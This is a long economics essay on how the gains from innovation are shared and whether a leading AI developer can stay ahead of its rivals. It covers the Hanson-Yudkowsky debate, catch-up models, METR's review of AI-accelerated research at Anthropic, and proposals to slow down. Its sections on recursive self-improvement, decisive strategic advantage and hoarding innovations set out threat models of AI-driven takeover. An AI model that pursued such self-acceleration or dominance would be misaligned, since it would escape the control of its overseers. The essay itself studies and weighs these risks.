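The share of the benefit that innovators keep also differs greatly between industries, which an average for the whole economy doesn't show. Drug companies seem to keep a substantial part of the value of a new medicine while the patent lasts. Farming productivity has grown very fast without making farmers or equipment makers especially profitable. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) gives weather forecasting as an example of a field where the knowledge is public and users get the benefit through lower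 prices.

Stock-market gains reflect what investors expect companies to earn in future. Nordhaus used the internet boom of the late 1990s to show how far those expectations can be from his estimate. If new technology companies could keep 90 percent of the value they were creating, and keep it for a long time, their worth should have risen by about $5.8 trillion, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. At 7 percent, the rise should have been about $410 billion. In a later version, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, Nordhaus (2005) blamed the bubble on the fallacy in the title, which is to overlook that an alchemist who learns to make gold gets rich only while gold is still scarce.

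Basis Point Insight's *The War on Billionaires Is Dangerous Nonsense* applies the 2.2 percent to Jeff Bezos's $273 billion fortune and concludes that he created $12.7 trillion for the rest of society. The estimate can't support this conclusion, because a fortune in shares includes normal returns and investors' expectations, other shareholders own most of Amazon, and an average over all American innovation is weak evidence about one company.

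### How far to trust it

The weakest part of the estimate is its method for finding α, which uses only how margins move when productivity growth changes. If innovators earn a steady income from old patents and well-known brands, the method counts that income as an ordinary return on capital, and the estimate of α is too low.

Business cycles could also make α too high, because factories are busier in a boom, so profits and measured productivity both rise even if nobody has invented anything. When Nordhaus tried a version of the model that followed profits from year to year, it produced impossible results, such as profits that grew instead of decaying. He blamed the business cycle and dropped that version.

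He also compared American productivity with American profits, although innovations cross borders in both directions. He could not tell whether this made his estimate too high or too low.

Nordhaus's data stop in 2001, before Google, Amazon and Facebook became some of the most valuable companies in the world. Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger found that listed American companies charged, on average, 21 percent more than the cost of making one more unit in 1980 and 61 percent more in 2016. Other economists dispute the size of the increase, and companies need some of that margin to pay for research and software. But if market power has grown this much, innovators may now keep more than they did in the period Nordhaus studied.

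None of these problems seems large enough to raise innovators' share of the benefit from 2 percent to a majority. Schumpeterian profits were only about 4 percent of all corporate profits in his estimate. Even if they were ten times as large, innovators would have kept less than a quarter of the total benefit.

### Ideas gained and customers lost

One company's research can help another by giving it ideas, or hurt it by taking its customers. A tile maker's research on ceramics may help a spark plug maker, which also works with ceramics but sells to different customers. The same research may hurt a carpet maker, which competes with the tile maker to cover floors but has little to learn from it.

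*Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) used such differences to separate the two effects. It measured how close American companies were in technology by comparing the fields they patented in, and how close they were in the market by comparing the industries they sold in. It then looked at what happened to a company when others close to it in each sense did more research.

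Companies became more productive when other companies working on similar technologies did more research, and lost market value when their competitors did. The gains were much larger than the losses. An extra dollar of accumulated research raised the output of the economy by about 55 cents a year but was worth only about 21 cents a year to the company that paid for it. Economists call these the social and private returns.

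Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, repeated the work with 1,985 companies and data up to 2015. The calculation needs only a few numbers. The median company sold $2.345 of goods a year for each dollar of accumulated research. A 1 percent increase in a company's own research raised its output by 0.015 percent, and a 1 percent increase in its technological neighbours' research raised it by 0.231 percent. A 1 percent increase in its competitors' research lowered its market value by 0.086 percent, and the researchers assumed that half of this came from lost sales. So

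private return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.086/2) = 13.6 percent,

social return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231) = 57.7 percent.

Sales taken from competitors count towards the private return but not the social one, because the competitors lose what the company gains. In these figures, such sales account for about three-quarters of what a company earns from research. A company may therefore have a strong reason to do research that is worth little to anyone else, although on average the spillovers more than offset this.

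The simple formulas treat all companies as equally large and equally close to one another. Companies in the same field may also do more research at the same time because the field is promising, which can look like a spillover. To test for this, Lucking and colleagues used changes in tax credits, which make research cheaper for reasons unrelated to how promising the field is. The effect of neighbours' research on productivity held up, but its effect on market value fell by about two-thirds.

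Okumura (2026), in *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation*, argues that counting the full price of sales taken from competitors as a gain makes research look too profitable for the company that does it. The company has to pay workers and suppliers to make the extra goods. A tile maker that takes a $10 sale from a competitor gains much less than $10 after these costs.

When an innovator takes business from a competitor, customers can lose too. If a worker moves from a firm that charges far more than its costs to one that charges just above them, customers lose output they valued more than what they gain. Okumura finds that small innovators tend to draw workers away from firms with higher markups, so their research would often be worth less to society than it costs if it produced no spillovers. With the spillovers that Bloom and colleagues estimated, he puts the social return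 at 6.24 times the private return, compared with 2.62 times under their accounting for the same economy. His figure implies that innovators get an even smaller share of the benefit, but it depends on a model of how companies set prices, which is hard to test.

A company that gets 14 of every 58 cents keeps about 24 percent, roughly ten times Nordhaus's figure. The two results are compatible. The 14 cents includes the normal return, which Nordhaus left out. The 58 cents covers only extra output at listed companies, including the one that paid for the research, whereas Nordhaus divided by the gains from all productivity growth, including growth that no company's research department had paid for.

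### Adding up the whole economy

Another way to estimate the total benefit is to trace individual innovations from research spending to the customer. In 1977, Mansfield and several colleagues did this for 17 industrial innovations. The median social return was 56 percent a year, and the median private return was 25 percent. In about 30 percent of the cases, the innovator earned so little that no firm would have gone ahead had it known the outcome, even though society benefited greatly.

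Researchers who choose cases tend to choose successes, however. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, avoided this by adding up all American research, including the failures, and comparing it with all growth. They imagined that the country stopped innovating for one year and then carried on with the same projects. It would save a year's research spending, but would be a year late in reaching every later level of productivity. The ratio of benefits to costs is

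(g / r) / (x / y),

where g is the growth in income per person that a year of research produces, r is the discount rate, and x/y is research spending as a share of national income. In the United States, g is about 1.8 percent and x/y about 2.7 percent. With a discount rate of 5 percent, a dollar of research returns about $13.

This calculation assumes that growth would stop without formal research. New companies, workers' experience and investment in machinery also contribute to growth, and new ideas take time to spread. Accounting for these factors would lower the estimated return. But official statistics miss much of the value of better products and longer lives, and the calculation so far leaves out other countries' gains. After Jones and Summers adjusted for all of these factors, their estimates ranged from about $4 to about $20 per dollar, according to ITIF.

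These are averages, so they can't show what the next dollar of research would achieve. They also don't directly measure who gets the benefit, but they allow a rough estimate. If companies earned exactly a normal return, each dollar of research would bring them benefits worth a dollar today. That would be 25 percent of the total benefit at the low estimate and 5 percent at the high one. Adding a couple of percent for Schumpeterian profits hardly changes these shares. The government pays for part of this research without expecting a profit, so the companies' share is probably somewhat lower.

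### The other winners, and the losers

Consumers get most of the rest, because competition eventually turns lower costs into lower prices. Imitators gain less than one might expect. If one rival matches the tile maker after a year and the other eight after two, the early rival earns an extra $5 million in the year before the price falls. But if imitation costs 65 percent as much as the original research, the average in Mansfield's sample, that rival has spent $5.2 million, slightly more than the extra it earned.

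Some of the innovator's workers share in its profits. Patrick Kline, Neviana Petkova, Heidi Williams and Owen Zidar compared American firms whose patent applications were initially allowed with similar firms whose applications were initially rejected. When a valuable patent made a firm more productive, workers received about 30 cents of each extra dollar. Most of the workers' share went to men, to people in the upper half of the pay scale and to those who had worked there since the firm applied. Pay for new hires did not rise. Firms presumably pay most to keep the workers who are hardest to replace, often those who know how the invention works.

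Innovations also benefit people in other countries. Jonathan Eaton and Samuel Kortum fitted a model of invention and diffusion to the United States, Japan, Germany, France and Britain. They estimated that American and Japanese research together produced at least two-thirds of the growth in each of the five countries. By that estimate, Germany, France and Britain owed most of their growth to foreign research, even though all three did a lot of research themselves.

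A large total gain can still leave some people worse off. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced telephone operators with automatic switches in over half of the American network. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found that young women who grew up afterwards were as likely to have a job as those before them, because offices, restaurants and other employers hired them. But women who were operators when the switches arrived were more likely than similar women to be in lower-paid work or out of work ten years later.

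Owners of old equipment also lose, as the tile makers with old kilns did. In principle, the winners gain enough to compensate those who lose and still come out ahead, but they usually don't have to compensate anyone. Someone who loses a trade at 50 may never benefit much from cheaper tiles or telephone calls.

### Users and developers of AI

AI developers seem to have kept little of the value of their models so far. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson offered a sample of American adults different amounts of money to go without generative AI for a month. Users wanted $98 on average, which comes to roughly $97 billion for 2024 across about 82 million adult users. This is consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. The main developers' American revenue from generative AI that year was about $7 billion, or about 7 percent of revenue and consumer surplus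 combined.

A developer can also have large revenue and still lose money. OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion, so its investors were in effect paying for part of what users received. Meanwhile, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI developers use, reported a profit of about $73 billion for the year that ended in January 2025. As with EMI's scanner, much of the money went to a company that held a complementary input.

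The $97 billion is a rough estimate, partly because people often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. The survey measured the loss of all generative AI at once, so it can't show what any one model is worth when a similar one is free. It left out businesses' use of AI and the losses of writers and illustrators whose customers now use a chatbot. Developers' revenue has grown very fast since then, so their share of the benefit may have changed.

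Investors expect developers to earn much more in future. In October 2024, they valued OpenAI at $157 billion. If the annual surplus of $97 billion grew by 3 percent a year, it would be worth about $1.4 trillion at a 10 percent discount rate, and OpenAI's valuation alone was 11 percent of that. Investors were also counting on far faster growth, business customers and the rest of the world, which this comparison leaves out. But even a fast-growing market can disappoint them if competition passes the gains on to users, as it did with many internet companies after 2000.

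### Whether scale could change the split

Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) that the market for the most capable models could become much more concentrated. Training a model is expensive, but answering one more question costs little. If training costs $1 billion, a developer with 100 million subscribers has to recover $10 from each, while one with 10 million has to recover $100. If both charge $50, the larger developer makes a large profit and the smaller one loses money. The same model can also write software, draft contracts and tutor children, so a developer can spread the training cost over many markets.

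Some of these advantages could reinforce themselves. More customers provide more data about what a model gets wrong, which helps the developer improve it and attract more customers. A better model can also help build the next one. Korinek and Vipra worry that one or two companies could come to dominate the market, and that companies that also own data centres or popular software could make it hard for competitors to reach customers.

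They also describe competition among the leading developers as fierce, so their warning is about the future. So far, rivals with other income, such as Google and Meta, have been able to pay for expensive training without a large market share. Developers must pay for training again with each generation. Many customers can switch models in an afternoon, and open-weight models limit what anyone can charge for results that are six or seven months old.

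Baumol and others argued in the 1980s that even a monopoly can't charge much above cost if a competitor can easily enter and leave its market. This description fits frontier AI poorly, because an entrant needs billions of dollars of chips and can't recover the cost of a failed training run. It fits older AI capabilities better, because many companies can provide them.

The disagreement comes down to how quickly the innovator's share declines. Suppose a developer initially keeps 50 percent of the value of a new model, far more than Nordhaus's 7 percent. If competition halves that share every six months, λ is about 1.4, and the formula gives the developer 2.4 percent of the total value. If self-reinforcing advantages hold λ down to 2 percent a year, the developer gets 39 percent. Its power to charge high prices today therefore matters less than whether it can still charge them in ten years.

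Competitors copy models quickly, which suggests that λ is high for any single model. It could be much lower for a company that keeps replacing its model with a better one, because customers may stay although each model soon loses its advantage. Microsoft and Google kept large profits for decades in this way, even though rivals could copy most of their individual features. Governments could also change the split by taxing the profits or stopping a company from favouring its own products.

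### A small share and a large advantage

An innovator can keep a tiny share of the benefit and still gain a large advantage over its rivals. World output was about $110 trillion in 2024. A technology that raised it by 1 percent would be worth $1.1 trillion a year, and an innovator that kept 2.2 percent of that would receive about $24 billion a year. A rival that benefited only as other users did would have no comparable sum to spend on research, chips or acquisitions.

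An innovator's competitive position depends on how its gain compares with each rival's, not with everyone else's combined. Suppose an innovation is worth $100 billion in total and the innovator keeps $2 billion. If its main rival gets $200 million and consumers get almost everything else, the innovator gains $1.8 billion more than the rival while keeping only 2 percent of the total. If the rival instead makes $3 billion from the same idea because it has better factories, the innovator is richer than before but has gained $1 billion less than the rival.

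## Whether a fast-improving leader can stay ahead

An AI developer can use its best model to build a better one, so its lead could grow even while rivals copy its methods. A better way of firing tiles, by contrast, doesn't help anyone invent the next one. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this possibility for AI in 2008, when AI was of almost no use in AI research. In November 2026, outside reviewers estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI.

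### The company that kept its tools to itself

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which the two debated. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools good for improving one another. It sells a few minor patents but keeps its main improvements to itself and uses them to make its toolmakers more productive. It plans to continue until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

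He thought Douglas Engelbart, an American computer pioneer, had come closest to trying it. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. His team showed the public the first computer mouse in 1968, along with hypertext and video conferencing. But these inventions didn't make the team radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed.

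Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small improvements in addition to a few key insights. These improvements usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools. A company that keeps its tools secret has to find all of them itself.

Hanson then listed conditions that affect the best competitor's lead over the others. The lead tends to be larger when competitors have unequal resources, when winning once makes it easier to win again, and when quality depends on a few crucial choices. It tends to be smaller when competitors buy inputs from one another or can find out what the others are doing. He noted that our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, while farming and industry produced much less unequal results. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily, partly because people had come to share more standards.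 British textile machinery fits this account, although it also shows that information can leak decades before most rivals catch up.

Yudkowsky agreed that these conditions mattered but added one he called recursivity, which is how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team didn't. Engelbart's tools helped his staff handle documents but didn't make them cleverer. An AI that improved its own design would get better at improving designs, so its gains could build up faster than they spread to competitors. Yudkowsky expected the resulting jump in ability to take weeks or hours.

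Yudkowsky expected a developer's improvements to stay with that developer. In 2008, researchers were building AI systems in so many different ways that an improvement to one would have been little use in another. Hanson expected the designs to become more alike, as they usually do when a new technology matures, and thought this would make improvements easier to share.

### What AI progress has shown since

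Events have so far favoured Hanson on sharing. Nearly all language models use the transformer, so a developer can often apply a rival's new technique to its own models. AI progress has also relied on far more computing power than Yudkowsky expected. He guessed in 2008 that a desktop computer of the time could run a mind about as capable as a human's. If he had been right, a small group might have taken the lead with a clever program. But the leading developers have had to buy chips and build data centres, which takes time and is hard to hide.

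Yudkowsky was right about other things. Hanson thought highly of Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by having people enter millions of facts by hand. Yudkowsky expected it to fail, and general learning methods have since far outperformed it. Hanson also thought that scientists were slightly more likely to reach machine intelligence by scanning a human brain than by writing AI programs, but brain scanning has progressed much less.

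The short lags between AI developers since 2023 look more like Hanson's shared growth than Yudkowsky's sudden jump. But people did most of the research in those years, and Yudkowsky was predicting what would happen once AI could do it. The lags are therefore weak evidence about which of them was right on the main question.

### A steady lag can hide a growing gap

Economists Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps supplied a useful way to think about the problem in 1966. In their model, the technology people use improves faster the further it is behind the best available knowledge, and a better-educated workforce closes the gap sooner. A similar equation for two developers is

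dG/dt = gL − gF − λG.

G is the gap between the leader and the follower, measured as the natural logarithm of the leader's capability divided by the follower's. Each developer's own research would raise the logarithm of its capability by gL per year for the leader and gF for the follower. λ is the yearly rate at which the follower closes the gap by copying. If both stopped doing research and λ were 2, copying would halve G about every four months.

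When the leader starts to pull away, the follower has more to copy and so learns faster. The gap stops growing when copying exactly makes up for the leader's faster research, which happens when

G = (gL − gF) / λ.

Dividing G by gL gives the lag in years. The table shows where the gap settles for some invented rates.

| Leader's rate (gL) | Follower's own rate (gF) | Copying rate (λ) | Gap (G) | Leader's capability relative to follower's | Lag |
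|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.6 times | 3 months |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 12 times | 5 months |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 4.5 times | 3 months |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 148 times | 10 months |

When only the leader's research speeds up, from 2 to 6, the lag rises only from three months to five, but the leader goes from 1.6 times as capable as the follower to 12 times as capable. The leader now makes as much progress in five months as it used to make in 15.

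If both developers triple their research speed, the lag stays at three months but the capability ratio rises to 4.5, so someone who measured only the lag would miss the change. With λ at 2, the lag can never settle above six months, however fast the leader improves.

These results depend on how copying works. Nelson and Phelps made the rate of catching up proportional to the percentage gap, so a follower that is far behind learns much faster than in the logarithmic version. In their version, a leader improving at a rate of 6 would be only 3.5 times as capable as a follower with a rate of 1, and about two and a half months ahead. Nobody has enough data to say which version fits AI developers better.

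The copying rate could also fall as the leader speeds up. If the leader makes several advances while a follower is still training a model that uses an earlier one, the follower has to choose between finishing its training run and starting again with the newer ones.

### From a lead to control

Besides earning high profits, a developer with a large enough lead in AI might be able to dominate the world completely. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage. He thought that whether a project gains one depends largely on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that takes days, a project with a lead of a few months could complete the transition before its nearest rival starts. If it takes decades, many projects will probably go through the transition at the same time and learn from one another.

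Even a far better AI model wouldn't automatically give its owner control over other countries. The owner would need weapons, factories and people willing to follow its orders, and its rivals would try to stop it once they saw the danger. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years without giving the United States control over Soviet decisions. But an atomic bomb couldn't help build more bombs or find targets, and AI may be able to do both, so a very large lead in AI could be worth more than that monopoly.

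A twelvefold lead needn't be decisive. MiniMax and Zhipu are still in business, even though Anthropic probably already has a lead of about this size over them if capability means effective compute (the amount of computation multiplied by how well a developer uses it).

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, set out a gradual version of Bostrom's argument in *Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to Decisive Strategic Advantage* (2019). As progress speeds up, each month of lead gives a larger advantage. The leader can also hoard its innovations, keeping them secret while still using everything its competitors publish. In the catch-up equation, hoarding lowers λ. Halving λ doubles G, which is why the ratio in the last row of the table rises from 12 to 148.

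Most developers would find it hard to keep their innovations to themselves. They have to sell access to their models to pay for chips, and rivals can distil any model they sell. Employees who leave take secrets with them, and competitors may respond to hoarding by publishing less of their own research. A leader can avoid some of these problems by selling an older model and using its newest one only for its own research. But it gives up revenue, and a close competitor that sells its best model could use the money to catch up.

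Tom Davidson, a researcher at the British institute Forethought, asked in 2025 whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world without conquering anyone. Two economies that grow at the same percentage rate keep the same relative size. But if AI and robots could do nearly all work, a bigger economy could build more of them and do more research, so it might grow at a higher rate than a smaller one.

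Suppose an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so that its output Y after t years is

Y = Y₀ / (1 − aY₀t),

where Y₀ is its output at the start. Country A starts with an output of 100 and grows at 4 percent a year, and country B starts with 50 and grows at 2 percent, so a is 0.0004. After 20 years, A's output is 500 and B's is 83. A began twice as large and is now six times as large. Four years later, it is 26 times as large.

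Under the formula, A's output becomes infinite after 25 years, so the formula can only describe a limited period. A's growth would slow when it ran short of energy, minerals or land. A would then have to buy them from other countries, which could charge a high price or refuse to sell. B could also copy A's technology, and B's growth would then no longer depend only on its own size.

Davidson's idea has some historical support. Western countries' lead in income over the rest of the world grew greatly between 1820 and 2000, even though new technologies reached poor countries sooner and sooner. But no single Western country outgrew all the others, probably in part because they copied one another so well.

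### AI that speeds up its own research

The best evidence on whether AI is raising gL comes from METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models. For 11 weeks between August and October 2026, a small METR team examined test scores, computing data and staff surveys at Anthropic, and interviewed about 15 employees. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic seems to have made as much progress on tests in one year as in the previous two.

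METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a big discovery may have started it but can't explain why it lasted. METR tentatively estimates that help from AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. People are often bad at judging their own productivity, and METR found the answers hard to interpret.

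Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the tests are analysed. It falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other developers' models. This may be partly because Anthropic's models improved unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, a possibility METR raises in its summary (published in German by uncutnews.ch as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*). If so, some of the measured acceleration is Anthropic catching up with its competitors. The tests also consist mostly of tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may have sped up less.

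If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the study, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress in effective compute is

g = c + s,

where c comes from using more training compute and s from better techniques. To double g without changing c, a developer has to raise s to 2s + c. If c and s were equal at first, s has to triple. If s was twice as large as c, it has to grow 2.5-fold.

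Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments are equally important, so s grows with the square root of labour. Tripling s then takes nine times as much labour, and doubling it takes four times. The easiest improvements also run out sooner when research goes faster, so she guesses that AI is now speeding up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold, though she is very uncertain about this.

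In Cotra's figures, making researchers ten times faster only doubles the pace of progress, because a shortage of compute holds them back. Progress could still keep accelerating, since each better model speeds up the researchers further and so brings the next model sooner. Cotra says a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study. Because of diminishing returns, AI also has to help more and more just to keep progress at its present speed.

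Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI helps the company make two years of progress in one. The company's August risk report put the acceleration below that level, but METR considered it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, but has not published the forecasts behind the decision.

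### What faster research does to the gap

Suppose Anthropic's rate of progress, gL, has really doubled from 2 to 4 in the table's units. If followers still progress at a rate of 1 on their own and copy at a rate of 2, the leader's advantage will grow from 1.6 times to 4.5 times, and the followers' lag will grow from 3 months to 4.5 months.

But other developers also use AI for research. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick as saying the company was seeing early signs of self-improvement. If a follower's rate of improvement doubles too, the leader ends up 2.7 times as capable as the follower, and the lag stays at three months. METR studied only Anthropic, so its results don't show whether the gap between developers is growing.

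Followers can also use the leader's technology to speed up their own research. A Chinese developer that can't build a model as good as Claude may still be able to use Claude to write its software, at least until Anthropic finds and bans its accounts. It can also run an open-weight model on its own servers. A leader that wants to keep all the benefit of AI research assistance for itself has to avoid releasing its best assistants.

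Anthropic was already doing some of this. The acceleration that METR measured relied on three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October.

Anthropic was also hiding how it had sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that publishing it would risk giving others "a roadmap", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also said the details were commercially sensitive. This resembles the hoarding that Kokotajlo described, whatever Anthropic's reasons. Secrecy about the causes may slow rivals down, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether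 the acceleration is real.

### Using a lead to slow down

Some people want the leading developers to slow down so that safety research can keep up. Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, called for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that if democracies slow down by more than American companies' lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will overtake them. He therefore wants to make the lead as large as possible first.

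On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller research projects continued, which will make up for part of the delay. Amodei wrote that the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Six weeks is at most a quarter of a six- to 12-month lead over Chinese developers, but about half of a three-month lead over another American company.

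Amodei also wants the US Congress to require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic has set itself a 14-day wait, with an exception for safety work. A 90-day wait would be longer than the time between the unreleased models that METR studied, so it could slow the cycle considerably. The requirement would restrict the use of AI to speed up research, but people could still do research themselves.

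Followers would probably slow down too if the leaders did, because they would have less to copy. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to cyclists who ride close behind the leader to avoid the wind. It estimates that they are six to seven months behind American developers, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. The estimate covers every way of following, including distillation, stolen secrets and published ideas.

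In the catch-up equation, the follower slows down as the gap narrows because there is less to copy. In the first row of the table, the follower improves at a total rate of 2, and half of that comes from copying. If the leader cut its own rate from 2 to 1.5 and the follower kept its old speed, the follower would draw level after a year. Because the follower slows down too, the lag settles at two months. If the leader stops completely, the follower needs about four months to catch up, compared with three if it kept its old speed.

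The follower still gains ground in all of these cases. ChinaTalk expects that limiting American developers' compute or their use of AI for research would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it. Giving up some compute would shorten the lead relatively little, because each further step in capability takes several times as much compute. Researchers expect a 16-fold advantage in compute, which is four doublings, to give a lead of about 13 months, so halving American compute would shorten the lead by roughly three months.

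Another policy would let companies keep building models but make them wait longer before releasing them. Chinese developers would then have only older models to distil, and according to ChinaTalk the true gap would probably hold steady and might even widen. But this wouldn't slow the development of the leaders' most capable models. The companies' staff would still be using them, and the public would know less about them.

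Followers might also depend less on the leaders than ChinaTalk estimates. A developer with nothing new to copy can move its staff to original research, which would raise gF. ByteDance has already decided to develop its models without distillation. Unless a law or an agreement binds all the leaders, they can slow down only as much as the most determined of them is willing to.

Most safety rules would use up very little of the American lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the rules safety advocates have proposed would cost perhaps 1 to 2 percent, against a tenfold advantage in compute. These rules are much milder than a long pause, and most advocates of a pause want China to stop too.

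In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, GovAI researcher Zilan Qian doubts that American officials would ever decide their lead was large enough. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the country needed to be, and nobody had a clear answer. Chinese models have trailed American ones on many tests for the past year, but people still often describe China as catching up or about to win. Qian argues that they worry about Chinese strengths in other areas, many of which matter little to the most capable models, and that their fear of losing makes them overrate evidence that the US is losing.

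Amodei's plan to build a lead before slowing down could postpone the slowdown indefinitely if officials always want a larger lead. One way to widen the lead is to let AI speed up American research even more, which is what a slowdown is supposed to prevent. Anthropic emphasizes compute more, calling it the most important ingredient of frontier AI. Restricting China's access to chips could widen the lead without speeding up American research.

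Officials could more easily judge whether a lead is sufficient if they said what it was for. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities a country needs to lead in, by how much and for how long. A lead of a few months may be enough to repair software before attackers have an equally good hacking tool. Preventing another country from ever gaining a military advantage has no end date, so no lead measured in months would be enough.
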